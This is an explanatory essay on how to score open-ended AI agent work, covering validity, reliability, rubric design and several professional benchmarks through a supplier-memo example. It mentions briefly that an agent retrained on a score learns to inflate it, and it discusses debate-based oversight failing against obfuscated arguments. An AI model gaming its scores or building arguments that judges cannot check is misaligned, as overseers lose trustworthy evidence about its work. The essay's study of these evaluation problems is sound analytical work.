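# Measuring the quality of open-ended work by AI agents in organisations

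## What a quality score for an agent's work has to capture

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and files, with little or no human help. Companies now give agents work that used to go to analysts, designers, programmers and junior lawyers, and get back finished pieces of work, called deliverables, such as a memo, a spreadsheet, a design file or a change to a program. Somebody then has to judge how good a deliverable is, either to decide whether to release it or to choose between two AI systems. This is hard because most of the work is open-ended. Many different deliverables would be acceptable, some better than others, and no answer key can determine the score.

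Suppose a manufacturer buys the same pump seal from three suppliers and wants to keep one. The head of purchasing gives an agent a folder of 40 company files (contracts, price lists, invoices, delivery records, inspection reports and some email) and asks for a two-page memo recommending which supplier to keep. Supplier A charges the least but often delivers late. Supplier B is punctual but costs more. Supplier C has done well on both price and punctuality, but only for seven months. The agent opens the files, pulls figures into a working spreadsheet, drafts the memo, checks it and hands it over.

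Two good memos on this folder may share hardly a sentence. One might recommend B and open with the hourly cost of an idle production line. Another might recommend A, on condition that a new contract sets a financial penalty for late delivery, and base its case on total spending over three years. A competent purchasing manager could accept either. But if an agent misreads the notice period in A's contract, its memo is worse, whichever supplier it recommends.

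Unlike the supplier memo, the question "How much did the company pay Supplier B in March?" has one right answer, and a program can compare the agent's figure with a stored one. Most AI benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, have worked like this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that exact matching against a stored answer was the most common metric. Exact matching can't score the memo as a whole, and neither can similarity to a reference text. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, observes that each type of file has its own requirements of use, so text similarity cannot replace checks of structure and function. Anyone can check the parts of the memo that have one right answer, such as the March total. It takes judgement to decide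 which facts belong in the memo, how much weight each should get, and whether the recommendation follows from them.

### From the goal to the decision

Scoring the memo comes near the end of a series of steps, and something can be lost at each one. Somebody turns a company goal into a task, the agent writes the memo, a judge scores it, and somebody uses the score to decide, for example, whether to release the memo, pay for it, retrain the agent, or replace the agent or the analyst who used to do the job.

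The company's goal is to have seals that arrive on time, at an acceptable cost, for the next few years. The request is to keep only *one* of the three suppliers, which rules out keeping two, even though two might serve the goal better. The folder also has gaps. For example, the plant manager may know that the owner of Supplier B is about to retire, but nobody wrote it down. An agent can therefore do the task perfectly while the company still makes a poor choice. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from professionals' actual work, acknowledges that its prompts supply the full context of each task, whereas in real life it often takes effort to find the context and understand what to work on. A score on a fully specified request doesn't measure that effort.

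The loss between the task and the deliverable is harder to see because the memo holds only part of what the agent did. Suppose the agent found two delivery logs that contradict each other, used the more recent one and didn't mention it. The two-page memo would read the same as if the logs had agreed. Or suppose the agent corrected a price in the text but not in the spreadsheet used to calculate the totals. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, describes a similar case from a financing project: when a client corrects a payment amount, the correction has to be made in the schedule that later calculations use, not just recorded in a change note. A judge who reads only the memo cannot score any of this.

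Scoring then reduces the memo to a number. Suppose two memos each get 80 out of 100. One lost its 20 points on layout and clumsy prose, the other on a wrong termination fee that would cost the company more than it saves in a year. The head of purchasing would treat these memos very differently, but their scores are the same. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that whoever reports a result must preserve the detail that a later claim will need, since an aggregate can make quite different situations indistinguishable.

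A score of 80 is also not enough to decide what to do with a piece of work. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a proposal for giving agent evaluations an explicit structure, separates scores from decisions. The decision to pass, review or block the work follows from named conditions with evidence attached, not from a threshold on the score. Under such a scheme, a memo with the wrong termination fee could be blocked whether it scored 80 or 95. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions that would justify using a fixed rule to act on a score: the rule must reflect what the outcomes are worth, be fair across subgroups, and have no harmful effects on the wider system.

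The evidence an organisation needs depends on the decision it is making. To decide whether to release a memo written by an agent, it needs evidence about that memo. To decide whether to replace an analyst with the agent, it needs evidence about how hundreds of memos the agent hasn't written yet would compare with the ones the analyst would have written. If it uses the score to retrain the agent, the agent learns to raise the score itself, and a measure becomes less informative once people or systems gain by raising it (Goodhart's law).

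Reynolds argues that we can't assess the chain by collecting good evidence for each link and adding it up. The example is a hypothetical law firm that wants a tool to draft research memos for lawyers to review. Suppose the underlying model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly when the benchmark supplies the legal text, and the lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in the tool's drafts. Even if both figures are right, a fifth of the finished memos will have a serious defect if the tool fails to find a controlling case on one request in five and the lawyers' procedure includes no fresh search. Multiplying the two percentages wouldn't reveal this defect, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the review study counted only the citations that were in the drafts.

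Two studies can fail to join up even when they measure the same thing on the same cases. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the memo after review. To predict the final memo from the benchmark score, the firm needs

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B).

The chance of a final result at a given benchmark score is a sum over the possible states of the draft. Each term is the chance of that result given the draft and the score, multiplied by the chance of such a draft at that score. A review study that pools drafts from many systems gives only P(Z | D), the chance of the result given the draft alone. That is an adequate substitute if the score adds no information about how review will go once the state of the draft is known. The condition fails if high-scoring systems make errors that read more fluently, because reviewers are more likely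 to trust such errors. The average catch rate then overstates how well review works for those systems.

### Proxy, validity and reliability

Nobody can measure the quality of a memo directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call things of this sort constructs. Other examples are socioeconomic status and the effectiveness of a teacher, which social scientists cannot observe and have to infer from what they can. A proxy is a quantity that people measure because they cannot directly measure the thing that matters. One of the paper's examples comes from American health care, where some programmes offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs and identify them by predicting their future costs. Two equally ill patients with unequal access to care run up different costs, so the proxy can miss people who need help but have had little care. For the supplier memo,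 length and the number of files cited are both proxies. A score from an experienced buyer is also a proxy, but a much better one.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of this social-science kind, and they borrow a framework with four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that selects some of those meanings and connects them to things one can observe. The third and fourth levels are the measurement instruments and the measurements themselves. "A good supplier memo" is a background concept, and it probably means one thing in purchasing and another in finance. A systematized version might be that a memo is good to the extent that the head of purchasing can make and defend the choice from it without reopening the folder. (A full version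 would also list the observable signs of this.) The instruments would be a scoring guide, often a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, together with the people who apply it and a rule for adding up the points, and the measurement is the 80 they produce.

The levels are useful because they separate two disputes that are easily confused. Someone in finance may object that the definition ignores cash flow. That dispute is about what "good" should mean, and joining it requires no knowledge of scoring. Someone else may accept the definition but object to the instrument, because the judges never open the contracts and so cannot tell whether the choice is defensible. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument, which makes it hard to know what the resulting numbers measure.

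Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it should reflect. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, and several apply directly to the memo. Content validity depends on whether the scoring guide covers what matters, including contract terms as well as prices. Discriminant validity is low if the scores track something else, such as length. Predictive validity is high if the company reverses fewer of the decisions it bases on high-scoring memos. Another aspect is the effect of the scoring itself, for example if analysts start to write for the scoring guide. All of these are matters of degree.

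The validity of a quality score also depends on how the score is used. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view, standard in educational testing, that validity is a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. A score supports an inference only together with further assumptions, which also need evidence. A score of 80 for an agent's memo could be good evidence that the memo covers the request but poor evidence that the agent can take over an analyst's job.

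Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgments of the same work give the same score. Jacobs and Wallach quote earlier work that sums up reliability as "can it be repeated?" and validity as "is it right?" They describe an experienced New York teacher who got 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching hardly changes that much in a year, so something was wrong with the measurement. For the memo, one would check whether a judge gives the same score a week later and whether a different judge also gives that score.

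A little notation shows why reliability isn't enough. Jacobs and Wallach write each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors are random, the average of many readings approaches the true height, provided the ruler has no bias. For judges of a memo the provision matters a great deal, so it helps to write the bias out:

score = quality + shared bias + random error.

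Adding more judges will average out random error but will not remove a bias that all of them share. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of AI models as judges, makes the same distinction, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

Judges are likely to share a bias towards polished work. Suppose a memo has a crisp summary, a clean table and a confident tone, but misses the fact that Supplier A's contract renews automatically for two years unless the company gives notice by the end of June. A plainer, overlong memo gives that date in its second paragraph. Five judges have ten minutes each and don't open the contracts. They give the polished memo between 86 and 90 and the plain one between 70 and 74. They agree closely on the wrong ranking, and adding five more judges who work the same way would only make everyone more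 confident in it. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, warns that raters who agree closely may have converged on surface cues only loosely related to quality. It also describes the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks for individual criteria, so even a separate mark for "accuracy" may partly reflect the memo's presentation.

A quality score still has to be reliable. If the five judges' scores had been spread over 40 points, a single judge's score would mean very little. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, calls reliability necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it should cover.

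### Three senses of quality

"Quality" can mean several things. Someone who calls a memo good may mean that it meets the brief, that it meets a professional standard, or that it was useful to the person who received it.

Meeting the brief is the easiest of these to define. The memo should name one supplier, run to two pages, be based on the files and arrive by the deadline. *DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents that carry out services for a client, separates necessary conditions from preferences. Work that fails any necessary condition can't be accepted, while preferences earn a graded mark. The framework also scores the work against the original brief. If the head of purchasing later asks about a fourth supplier, its absence doesn't count as a defect in the first version. By the same logic, a good revision doesn't erase the first version's faults.

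A seasoned analyst would do much that the brief never mentions. She would give the period that the figures cover, point out that seven months is a short record for Supplier C, and mention the cost of switching. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people in the same occupation share standards that are visible in their work but that task descriptions rarely mention. For example, the research report that a brokerage writes for investors invariably has a section on risks, whether or not the request mentions one. Professional standards also cover presentation, and the expert graders in Patwardhan and colleagues' benchmark often consider structure, style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. Polish is therefore a legitimate part of professional quality, but the judges in the example above treated it as a substitute for the rest. A standard that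 evaluators draw from past work will also contain some habit as well as substance, and the two may not be easy to tell apart.

A memo can meet the brief and professional standards and still be useless, for instance because the head of purchasing cannot explain its reasoning to her board. Xu and colleagues note that a report may contain correct numbers but fail to inform the decision it was for, and that its benefits depend on the people and the process around it. Liu and colleagues label usability separately from correctness, completeness, consistency and professionalism. Conversely, a rough half-page note without the requested format or the customary sections might be the most useful document she has, if she learns from it about the June deadline while there is still time to give notice.

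Useful work can still be followed by a bad outcome. The company might keep Supplier B because of an excellent memo, and B's factory could then flood in August. *JudgmentBench* makes the same point about court filings, where a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side. The supplier's later performance is therefore a poor score for a single memo, although outcomes across many memos could be more informative.

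Which sense of quality should count depends on the decision the score will inform. For deciding whether to pay an outside vendor, it is usually how well the work meets the brief, since that is what the vendor agreed to. If the agent is to replace the analyst, the professional standard also matters, including its unwritten parts. For deciding whether to keep commissioning supplier memos at all, the score should reflect whether the head of purchasing makes better decisions with them than without them.

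## Turning organisational work into tasks that can be scored

Whichever sense of quality an organisation chooses, a score is useful only if somebody can judge the work at acceptable cost and in time to act on the judgement. Work that meets this condition is evaluable. The supplier memo more or less qualifies, because an experienced buyer could check it against the main files in an afternoon, well before the company has to commit. If the head of purchasing asked instead whether the company should start making its own seals, an agent could write an equally polished memo, but nobody would find out for years whether the advice was good.

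Managers had this problem with employees long before they had it with agents, and organisation theorists worked out where it arises.

### What a manager can observe

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, William Ouchi (1979) reduced the problem to two questions: whether the firm can measure the results of the work, and whether it understands how the work produces them well enough to recognise good work by watching it. Managers in a tin can factory know what each operator should be doing, so they can supervise behaviour. The owner of a fashion boutique can't write down what makes a good salesperson but can count sales, and so can control the work by its results. The managers of the Apollo moon programme could use either method. Neither works well in a research laboratory, because nobody can specify the steps that lead to a discovery and its value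 may stay unclear for years. Ouchi argued that such an organisation has to choose its people carefully and rely on the norms they come to share, which he called clan control.

That last arrangement doesn't suit agents well. A law firm trusts a senior partner's judgement partly because it has watched her work for fifteen years, and it has no such history with a new model. But a company can log every step an agent takes, which it could never do with an analyst. The log helps only if somebody knows which steps good work requires. For the supplier memo, people can specify some steps, such as opening the contracts and looking up the notice dates, but can hardly specify others, such as weighing punctuality against price.

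In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson drew a similar grid for American government agencies but used different terms. He defined outputs as what staff do from day to day, and outcomes as how the world changes as a result. Wilson's outputs are therefore closer to Ouchi's behaviour than to Ouchi's outputs.

| | Managers can observe outcomes | Managers cannot observe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe outputs** | Production organisations, e.g. a tax office | Procedural organisations, e.g. an army in peacetime |
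| **Managers cannot observe outputs** | Craft organisations, e.g. an army at war | Coping organisations, e.g. a school or a diplomatic service |

The army appears twice in the grid because its commanders can observe different things in peacetime and in battle. In peacetime they can watch every drill but can't tell whether the drills would win a war. In battle they lose sight of what the soldiers are doing but can see who took the hill. Since what managers can observe depends on circumstances as well as on the kind of work, people can sometimes make work possible to evaluate by changing the circumstances.

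The supplier memo is closest to the procedural type. The company can see the memo and the log, but it will never learn how the two suppliers it dropped would have performed. Wilson thought that in procedural agencies, how people do their work comes to matter more than whether it achieves anything. The same could happen in a company that scores its memos only on form and method.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

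The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025) that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. In much of today's training, a model attempts a task many times, receives a verdict on each attempt and shifts towards the kinds of attempts that got good ones, so it learns little when verdicts are hard to get. Wei listed five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely matches the solution's quality, and it ranks solutions instead of just passing or failing them. A sudoku has most of these properties. An essay full of dubious factual claims is hard to check because verifying the claims takes longer than making them up.

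Preparation can make work easier to check, as Wei also pointed out. A buyer who spends two days writing down every notice date, fee and late delivery in the 40 files can then check the facts in any memo on that folder within minutes. The two days are worthwhile if the company wants to compare twenty AI systems on the folder, but mostly wasted if it needs only one memo.

Checking work takes less time than doing it, but how much less varies a lot. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that professionals took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task in the public part of GDPval. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes, more than a quarter as long. Evaluators for *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of freelance projects, needed an average of only 11.4 minutes for projects whose median completion time was 11.5 hours. But they worked under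 a 20-minute limit and answered a narrower question, whether a reasonable client would accept the work in place of a professional's. A quick check can also be shallow, as when the five judges ranked the polished memo first without opening the contracts.

There are reasons to doubt Wei's claim, at least in its simple form. Benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to check, so those are the tasks where improvement can be seen. The claim also fits writing poorly. Good prose has no easy objective check, yet Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of their benchmark because AI could already do many of the projects. The best agent they tested completed only 2.5% of the remaining projects, many of them in animation or 3D modelling, which a person can judge fairly quickly by eye.

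Wei could reply that models learned to write from a vast amount of human text, and that people can't check work by eye thousands of times at once. This seems right, but it narrows the claim to what models learn by having their attempts scored, which is one source of ability among several. Scores on the index have since risen quickly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3%. That fits Wei's prediction if developers found ways to automate such checks, and counts against it if the ability came from another source.

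### From a piece of work to a scored task

Turning the supplier memo into a test that many agents can take would require roughly the same work as making a professional benchmark.

Evaluators first have to choose a unit of work, and that choice largely determines what a score can mean. The unit might be a memo, a whole supplier review with its phone calls and site visits, or a year of purchasing. Patwardhan and colleagues chose single requests. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each, and had experienced people in those occupations write tasks based on their own work. Mazeika and colleagues chose whole projects, most of which clients had paid for, and sorted them by the categories of the freelance marketplace Upwork. They found the US government's standard catalogue of work activities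 too generic, because an entry such as "Read materials to determine needed actions" fits almost any job.

The test designers then freeze the inputs, so that every agent gets the same copy of the folder as it stood on one date. In the real company, a new inspection report might arrive while the analyst is writing. If the folder leaves the company, some of its contents may also have to change. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, replaced company names and logos with invented ones and blurred clients' faces.

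A frozen folder lacks what people knew but hadn't written down, such as that Supplier B's owner would soon retire. The test's author must either add a note with this information or accept a reference answer that ignores it. GDPval's reviewers had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete the task with the context provided. Liu and colleagues, who reconstructed long projects from real records, kept track of which material was original, reconstructed or assumed for the scenario. Adding such context makes the test fairer, but it also does part of the analyst's job for the agent.

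The brief must also specify what the agent has to hand over, for example a two-page memo in a common file format and the spreadsheet behind it. Mazeika and colleagues listed the deliverables in a section of every brief, and accepted only work that evaluators could open in a web-based viewer. When the original freelancer had delivered features that the benchmark's brief didn't mention, the evaluators received a note to ignore them. This is fair to the agents, but it gives no credit to a professional who correctly guesses what a client will want next.

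The next step is to set a standard for acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues asked whether a reasonable client would accept the work, Patwardhan and colleagues compared it with a professional's own work, and Liu and colleagues used written criteria. Experts reviewed those criteria and also checked that they matched the instructions. Without that check, an agent might lose points on the supplier memo for leaving out a risk table that nobody had asked for and few buyers would include.

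Finally, the makers discard tasks that fail review. Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. Liu and colleagues repaired or excluded anything with an unresolved gap in the evidence. Skipping this step would be unwise. The research firm SemiAnalysis screened another popular coding benchmark and flagged nearly half of its tasks as broken, according to the business site Under30CEO. But work with contradictory records or an unclear request is more likely to fail review, and much real work is like that, so the remaining tasks are tidier than the work the professionals started with.

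### What the conversion removes

Some work cannot be turned into tasks this way. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge (what people know from experience but have never written down), personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Test designers cannot supply tacit knowledge as files, give every agent a licence for a company's in-house system, or make a conversation with a colleague go the same way each time.

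They also tested shorter prompts, averaging 42% of the original length, that left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse than with the full prompts and struggled in particular to work out the context. The experiment used one model, now more than a year old, and an early version of the task set, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. It also removed several kinds of help together, so some of the drop may come from missing format instructions rather than difficulty in finding things out. Still, the result is direct evidence that converting work into a task with a detailed prompt can itself raise an agent's score.

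Mazeika and colleagues filtered more strictly, cutting Upwork's 64 categories of work to 43 before collecting any projects. They excluded work that needs interaction with the client (such as tutoring), work that needs a team (such as project management), and work whose results take time to appear (such as search-engine optimisation, since a website's ranking may take months to respond). Evaluation could be laborious, as long as the evaluators could do it on the spot. They then collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers, and a little over 200 of these passed review. Adding about 30 projects found online brought the final set to 240 projects in 23 categories. The set includes no coaching, recruiting, customer service or brand strategy.

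Excluding the messy parts of a job can make agents look more capable, but excluding content writing had the opposite effect because it removed projects that agents could already do. It is therefore unclear whether a score on the index overestimates or underestimates how much remote work AI could take over. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at both benchmarks and a similar one called APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go with real usefulness, but think that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could do the professions end to end, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

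GDPval's tasks were written requests that came with their context, and they involved no relationships built up over time. A news article, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, observed that models seemed to do less well on the benchmark in occupations that depend on such relationships or on sensing what a client really wants. If models did lose more often in those occupations, the explanation must lie at least partly in something other than those relationships.

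### Putting the difficulty back

In 2026 several groups tried to restore parts of organisational work that earlier benchmarks had left out. AA-Briefcase restores the search for context. Experts from consulting and technology companies built four fictional projects, each lasting several weeks, with 91 tasks in total (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing AA-Briefcase*, 2026). The agent has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 workplace chat messages, some of which contradict each other. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

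Artificial Analysis also worked out the smallest number of files an agent has to read to satisfy each criterion. The stronger models satisfied about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Scattered context therefore seems to make criteria harder to satisfy, although those that draw on many files may be harder for other reasons too. But these models also failed almost half of the criteria that needed only the prompt, so much of the difficulty comes from following instructions and getting the analysis right.

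Newer models have probably improved on the 3%. In early December, the top fifteen entries in the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, were all for models released since July.

Agents in AA-Briefcase start each task without their own earlier submissions, whereas a real analyst has to build on earlier work, including its mistakes. In DeliverBench, by Liu and colleagues, an agent keeps its working files from one subtask to the next, and nobody replaces a bad intermediate result with a correct one. The benchmark consists of 11 projects in fields such as financial due diligence, contract drafting and drug safety, split into 150 subtasks. Of the 661 input files, 64% arrive after the project has started. Simulated clients and reviewers respond to what the agent has asked or submitted, within roles and facts that experts laid down. This includes a little of the communication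 that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index left out, though Liu and colleagues accept that it doesn't capture open-ended dealings with a client.

Seven AI systems took the test. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 65.0 out of 100 on the final packages and reached 90 points on half of the subtasks. Every system scored between 11.3 and 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the earlier subtasks. In an interior design project, one agent recorded the client's wish to replace a dressing table with a chest of drawers, but its list of current decisions still included the dressing table. Agents could also recover from mistakes. In a forensic accounting project, Claude scored zero on one subtask because it failed to submit a workbook. It noticed this during the next subtask, rebuilt the workbook with 3,327 transactions, and finished with 84.1, the best final score on that project.

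The drop of 11 to 18 points may reflect changes in scoring as well as errors carried forward. The final evaluation added criteria about whether files agree and whether the package is fit to hand over, and certain fatal faults set the whole score to zero, so an agent could lose points without carrying any error forward. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to rerun the same projects with correct files supplied at every stage.

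GDPx covers more valuable and more specialised work. SemiAnalysis published it on 2 November 2026, with tasks in 11 fields including chip design, biology, software, finance and law. Under30CEO reports that the benchmark was partly a response to GDPval's fully specified prompts. In one GDPx finance task, by contrast, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent must find the facts in about 2,000 files. The default time limit is eight hours per task.

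The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, from the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports that every model scored zero in law and that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. According to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, each task receives a pass/fail or graded mark, depending on the field, the default score is the mean of three attempts, and all 11 fields count equally. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored zero in law and finance, therefore averaged just under 15% in the other nine fields.

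### Hard work or a strict rule

A score of 3% or 12% could mean that agents produce almost nothing useful, or that they produce mostly sound work that earns no credit under the rule.

The same work can receive very different scores depending on how its results on individual criteria are combined. Surge AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built GDP.pdf from 100 professional requests about long documents. GPT-5.5 came first with 25% when a task counted only if the response met every criterion, but on average it met 76.76% of the criteria. When each task has many criteria, even an agent that rarely fails any single one will often fail at least one.

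The 3% on AA-Briefcase comes from the same kind of rule, which makes the work look worse than it was. But the rule accounts for only part of the low score. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model earned even half of the available marks, so those tasks would have been beyond the models of June 2026 even under a more lenient rule. Even on DeliverBench, which gives partial credit, the best system fell 35 points short of a full score.

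The zeros in law on GDPx are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scores zero there but 36.6% on the law part of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, whose tasks include contract review, research memos and litigation support, so its zero is unlikely to mean that it can't do legal work. The tasks presumably differ in difficulty, but the scoring may differ as well. A zero from every model suggests a pass-or-fail rule, since graded scoring would usually give even a poor draft some marks. A pass mark can be hard to reach even when it is below 100%. On the tax part of *DAYJOB*, an attempt passes if it earns 95% of the marks, and the best model passes 10.8% of the time.

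GDPx scores also depend on factors largely unrelated to the work or the scoring rule. SemiAnalysis attributes part of the shortfall of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to safety filters. Tamindir notes that GPT-6 Astra moves into first place without the fields where the filters intervened, which were cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Such firms know the fields well, but they also have a commercial interest in tasks that current models fail.

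An all-or-nothing rule is more reasonable when errors take a lot of work to find and fix. A wrong termination fee may justify failing the whole memo, because the head of purchasing would have to reopen the folder to find it. A missing date in a table heading would take her a minute to fix, but a memo with only that error would also score zero.

### Work that still resists

Advice that takes years to show its effect can't meet the condition that a verdict should arrive in time. A company that builds a rubber-seal factory on a model's recommendation will have replaced the model long before it knows whether the factory makes money. A partial remedy is to make the agent give predictions that can be checked sooner, such as the price of rubber in six months or the share of rejects in a trial batch. These would expose careless forecasting. But the factory could still be a good investment after a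 bad trial batch, and the agent could forecast accurately while overlooking whatever makes the factory lose money.

Negotiation is hard to turn into a scorable task because its inputs can't be fixed in advance. If an agent renegotiates Supplier A's contract, the sales director's offers depend on what the agent writes, so no two agents face the same task. One could simulate the sales director, with fixed costs and a lowest acceptable price, and score how close the agent gets to that price. The score would then be only as good as the simulation. A real sales director will also remember next year how the other side behaved, which the price in this year's contract doesn't reflect.

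Conceptual research, such as proposing a new theory or a better definition of a problem, is close to Ouchi's laboratory. Researchers have no step-by-step procedure for deciding whether a new concept is worth having, as mathematicians do for checking a proof. A concept's value tends to become clear only from what other people do with it, and good researchers often disagree in the meantime.

Some AI researchers think much of this work could be evaluated if people broke it into parts that are easy to check. In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person split a hard question into easier ones, have AI assistants answer them, and combine the answers. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested having two AI systems argue opposite sides, so that the judge needs to examine only the point that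 decides the disagreement. For example, a judge might be able to settle a dispute over whether Supplier A is the cheapest by reading a single invoice.

This has two serious difficulties. The first is that the judge may have no single point to examine. *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Barnes, 2020) describes arguments with so many plausible steps that even an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is false can't find the faulty one. The second is that good work on the parts may not produce a good whole. In one of the DeliverBench due diligence projects, Claude averaged 88.4 on the subtasks, but its final package scored 54.6.

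The list of parts could be extended to include agreement between files, which can also be checked. This would catch contradictions between files and most factual errors in the supplier memo. It would help less with the choice between a cheap supplier and a punctual one. Once the buyer has confirmed every price, delay and notice period, there are no smaller facts left to look up, and somebody who knows the plant still has to judge how much a late delivery matters.

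## Breaking quality into written criteria

An experienced buyer may know within minutes that a supplier memo is good, but calling it "good" doesn't tell a second judge what to check or the agent's developer what to fix. A rubric breaks that opinion into statements about the memo that a judge can mark true or false one at a time. Each statement has a weight, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

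### Writing the criteria

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 finance and law professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work or on what clients ask them. They gave each question a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, 19,356 in all.

The expert first lists what an excellent answer would contain and which mistakes would spoil it. The expert then has the harder job of rewording each point so that a judge can check it on its own. For the supplier memo, judges could disagree about whether an answer "deals well with the contracts". A better criterion is "States that Supplier A's contract renews for two years unless the company gives notice by the end of June", which a judge can check without reading the contract because the criterion contains the answer. Akyürek and colleagues asked for criteria that are correct and self-contained, test one thing each, and are objective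 enough for most readers to reach the same verdict. Together the criteria had to cover everything that matters without overlapping, so that an answer wouldn't be penalised twice for one mistake.

The weights ran from −10 to +10. Experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then a number within that level's range. Negative weights penalise things a good answer would not contain, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

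A second specialist reviewed and edited each rubric, and an automated check compared it with the writing rules. Experts who had not written the task then reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. The median finance rubric has 16 criteria, so it probably contains about one that another professional would disagree with.

Even careful experts find it hard to write criteria that each test one thing. In one sample task from the benchmark, the user asks how a bank can keep its liquid reserves above the legal minimum after a shock in the bond market. An answer earns 10 points if it states all four steps on a list. An answer that states only three earns nothing, the same as one that states none.

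*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows partial credit. The benchmark has 101 research questions, on subjects from consumer purchases to history, and 2,593 criteria. A judge can mark each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied (for half the weight) or not satisfied. The best of three research agents scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, and the three ranked in the same order either way. AI judges matched human annotators much less often when half marks were available, and Sharma's team concluded that partial credit mainly adds ambiguity. That conclusion may be premature, because coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information, as Nagl (2026) points out in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, a review of how people and models grade law answers.

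Sharma and colleagues also separated mandatory criteria, weighted 4 or 5 (positive or negative), from optional ones, so that readers could tell dangerous gaps from a lack of polish. But their formula adds up the points from both, so an answer can fail a mandatory criterion and still score well. The distinction helps only if evaluators report the results for mandatory criteria separately.

### Turning the marks into a score

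Suppose the company writes a short rubric for the supplier memo:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct total cost for each supplier | 5 |
| Spots the renewal clause in Supplier A's contract | 4 |
| Makes a recommendation that follows from its figures | 3 |
| Keeps to two pages | 2 |
| Contains an invented figure | −5 |

Memo A misses the renewal clause but does everything else right. Memo B meets all four positive criteria, but it recommends Supplier C because only 0.4% of its seals fail inspection, a figure that appears in none of the 40 files.

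One way to score them is to give credit both for positive criteria met and for penalties avoided:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of penalties avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

The weights add up to 19. Memo A gets 5 + 3 + 2 for the criteria it meets and 5 for inventing nothing, for a score of 15/19, or 0.79. Memo B gets 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 but misses the last 5 points because it invents something, for a score of 14/19, or 0.74.

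Akyürek and colleagues use this formula to compare models on one category of criteria at a time, because in some tasks a category consists entirely of penalties. For their headline results, they subtract the penalties incurred from the points earned and divide by the sum of the positive weights, which gives Memo A 10/14 and Memo B 9/14. If P is the sum of the positive weights, N the total size of the possible penalties, and x the points earned minus the penalties incurred, the headline score is x/P and the first formula gives (x + N)/(P + N). Both scores rise with x, so they rank the memos in the same order on any single task. Averages over many tasks can rank models differently, because P and N vary from task to task.

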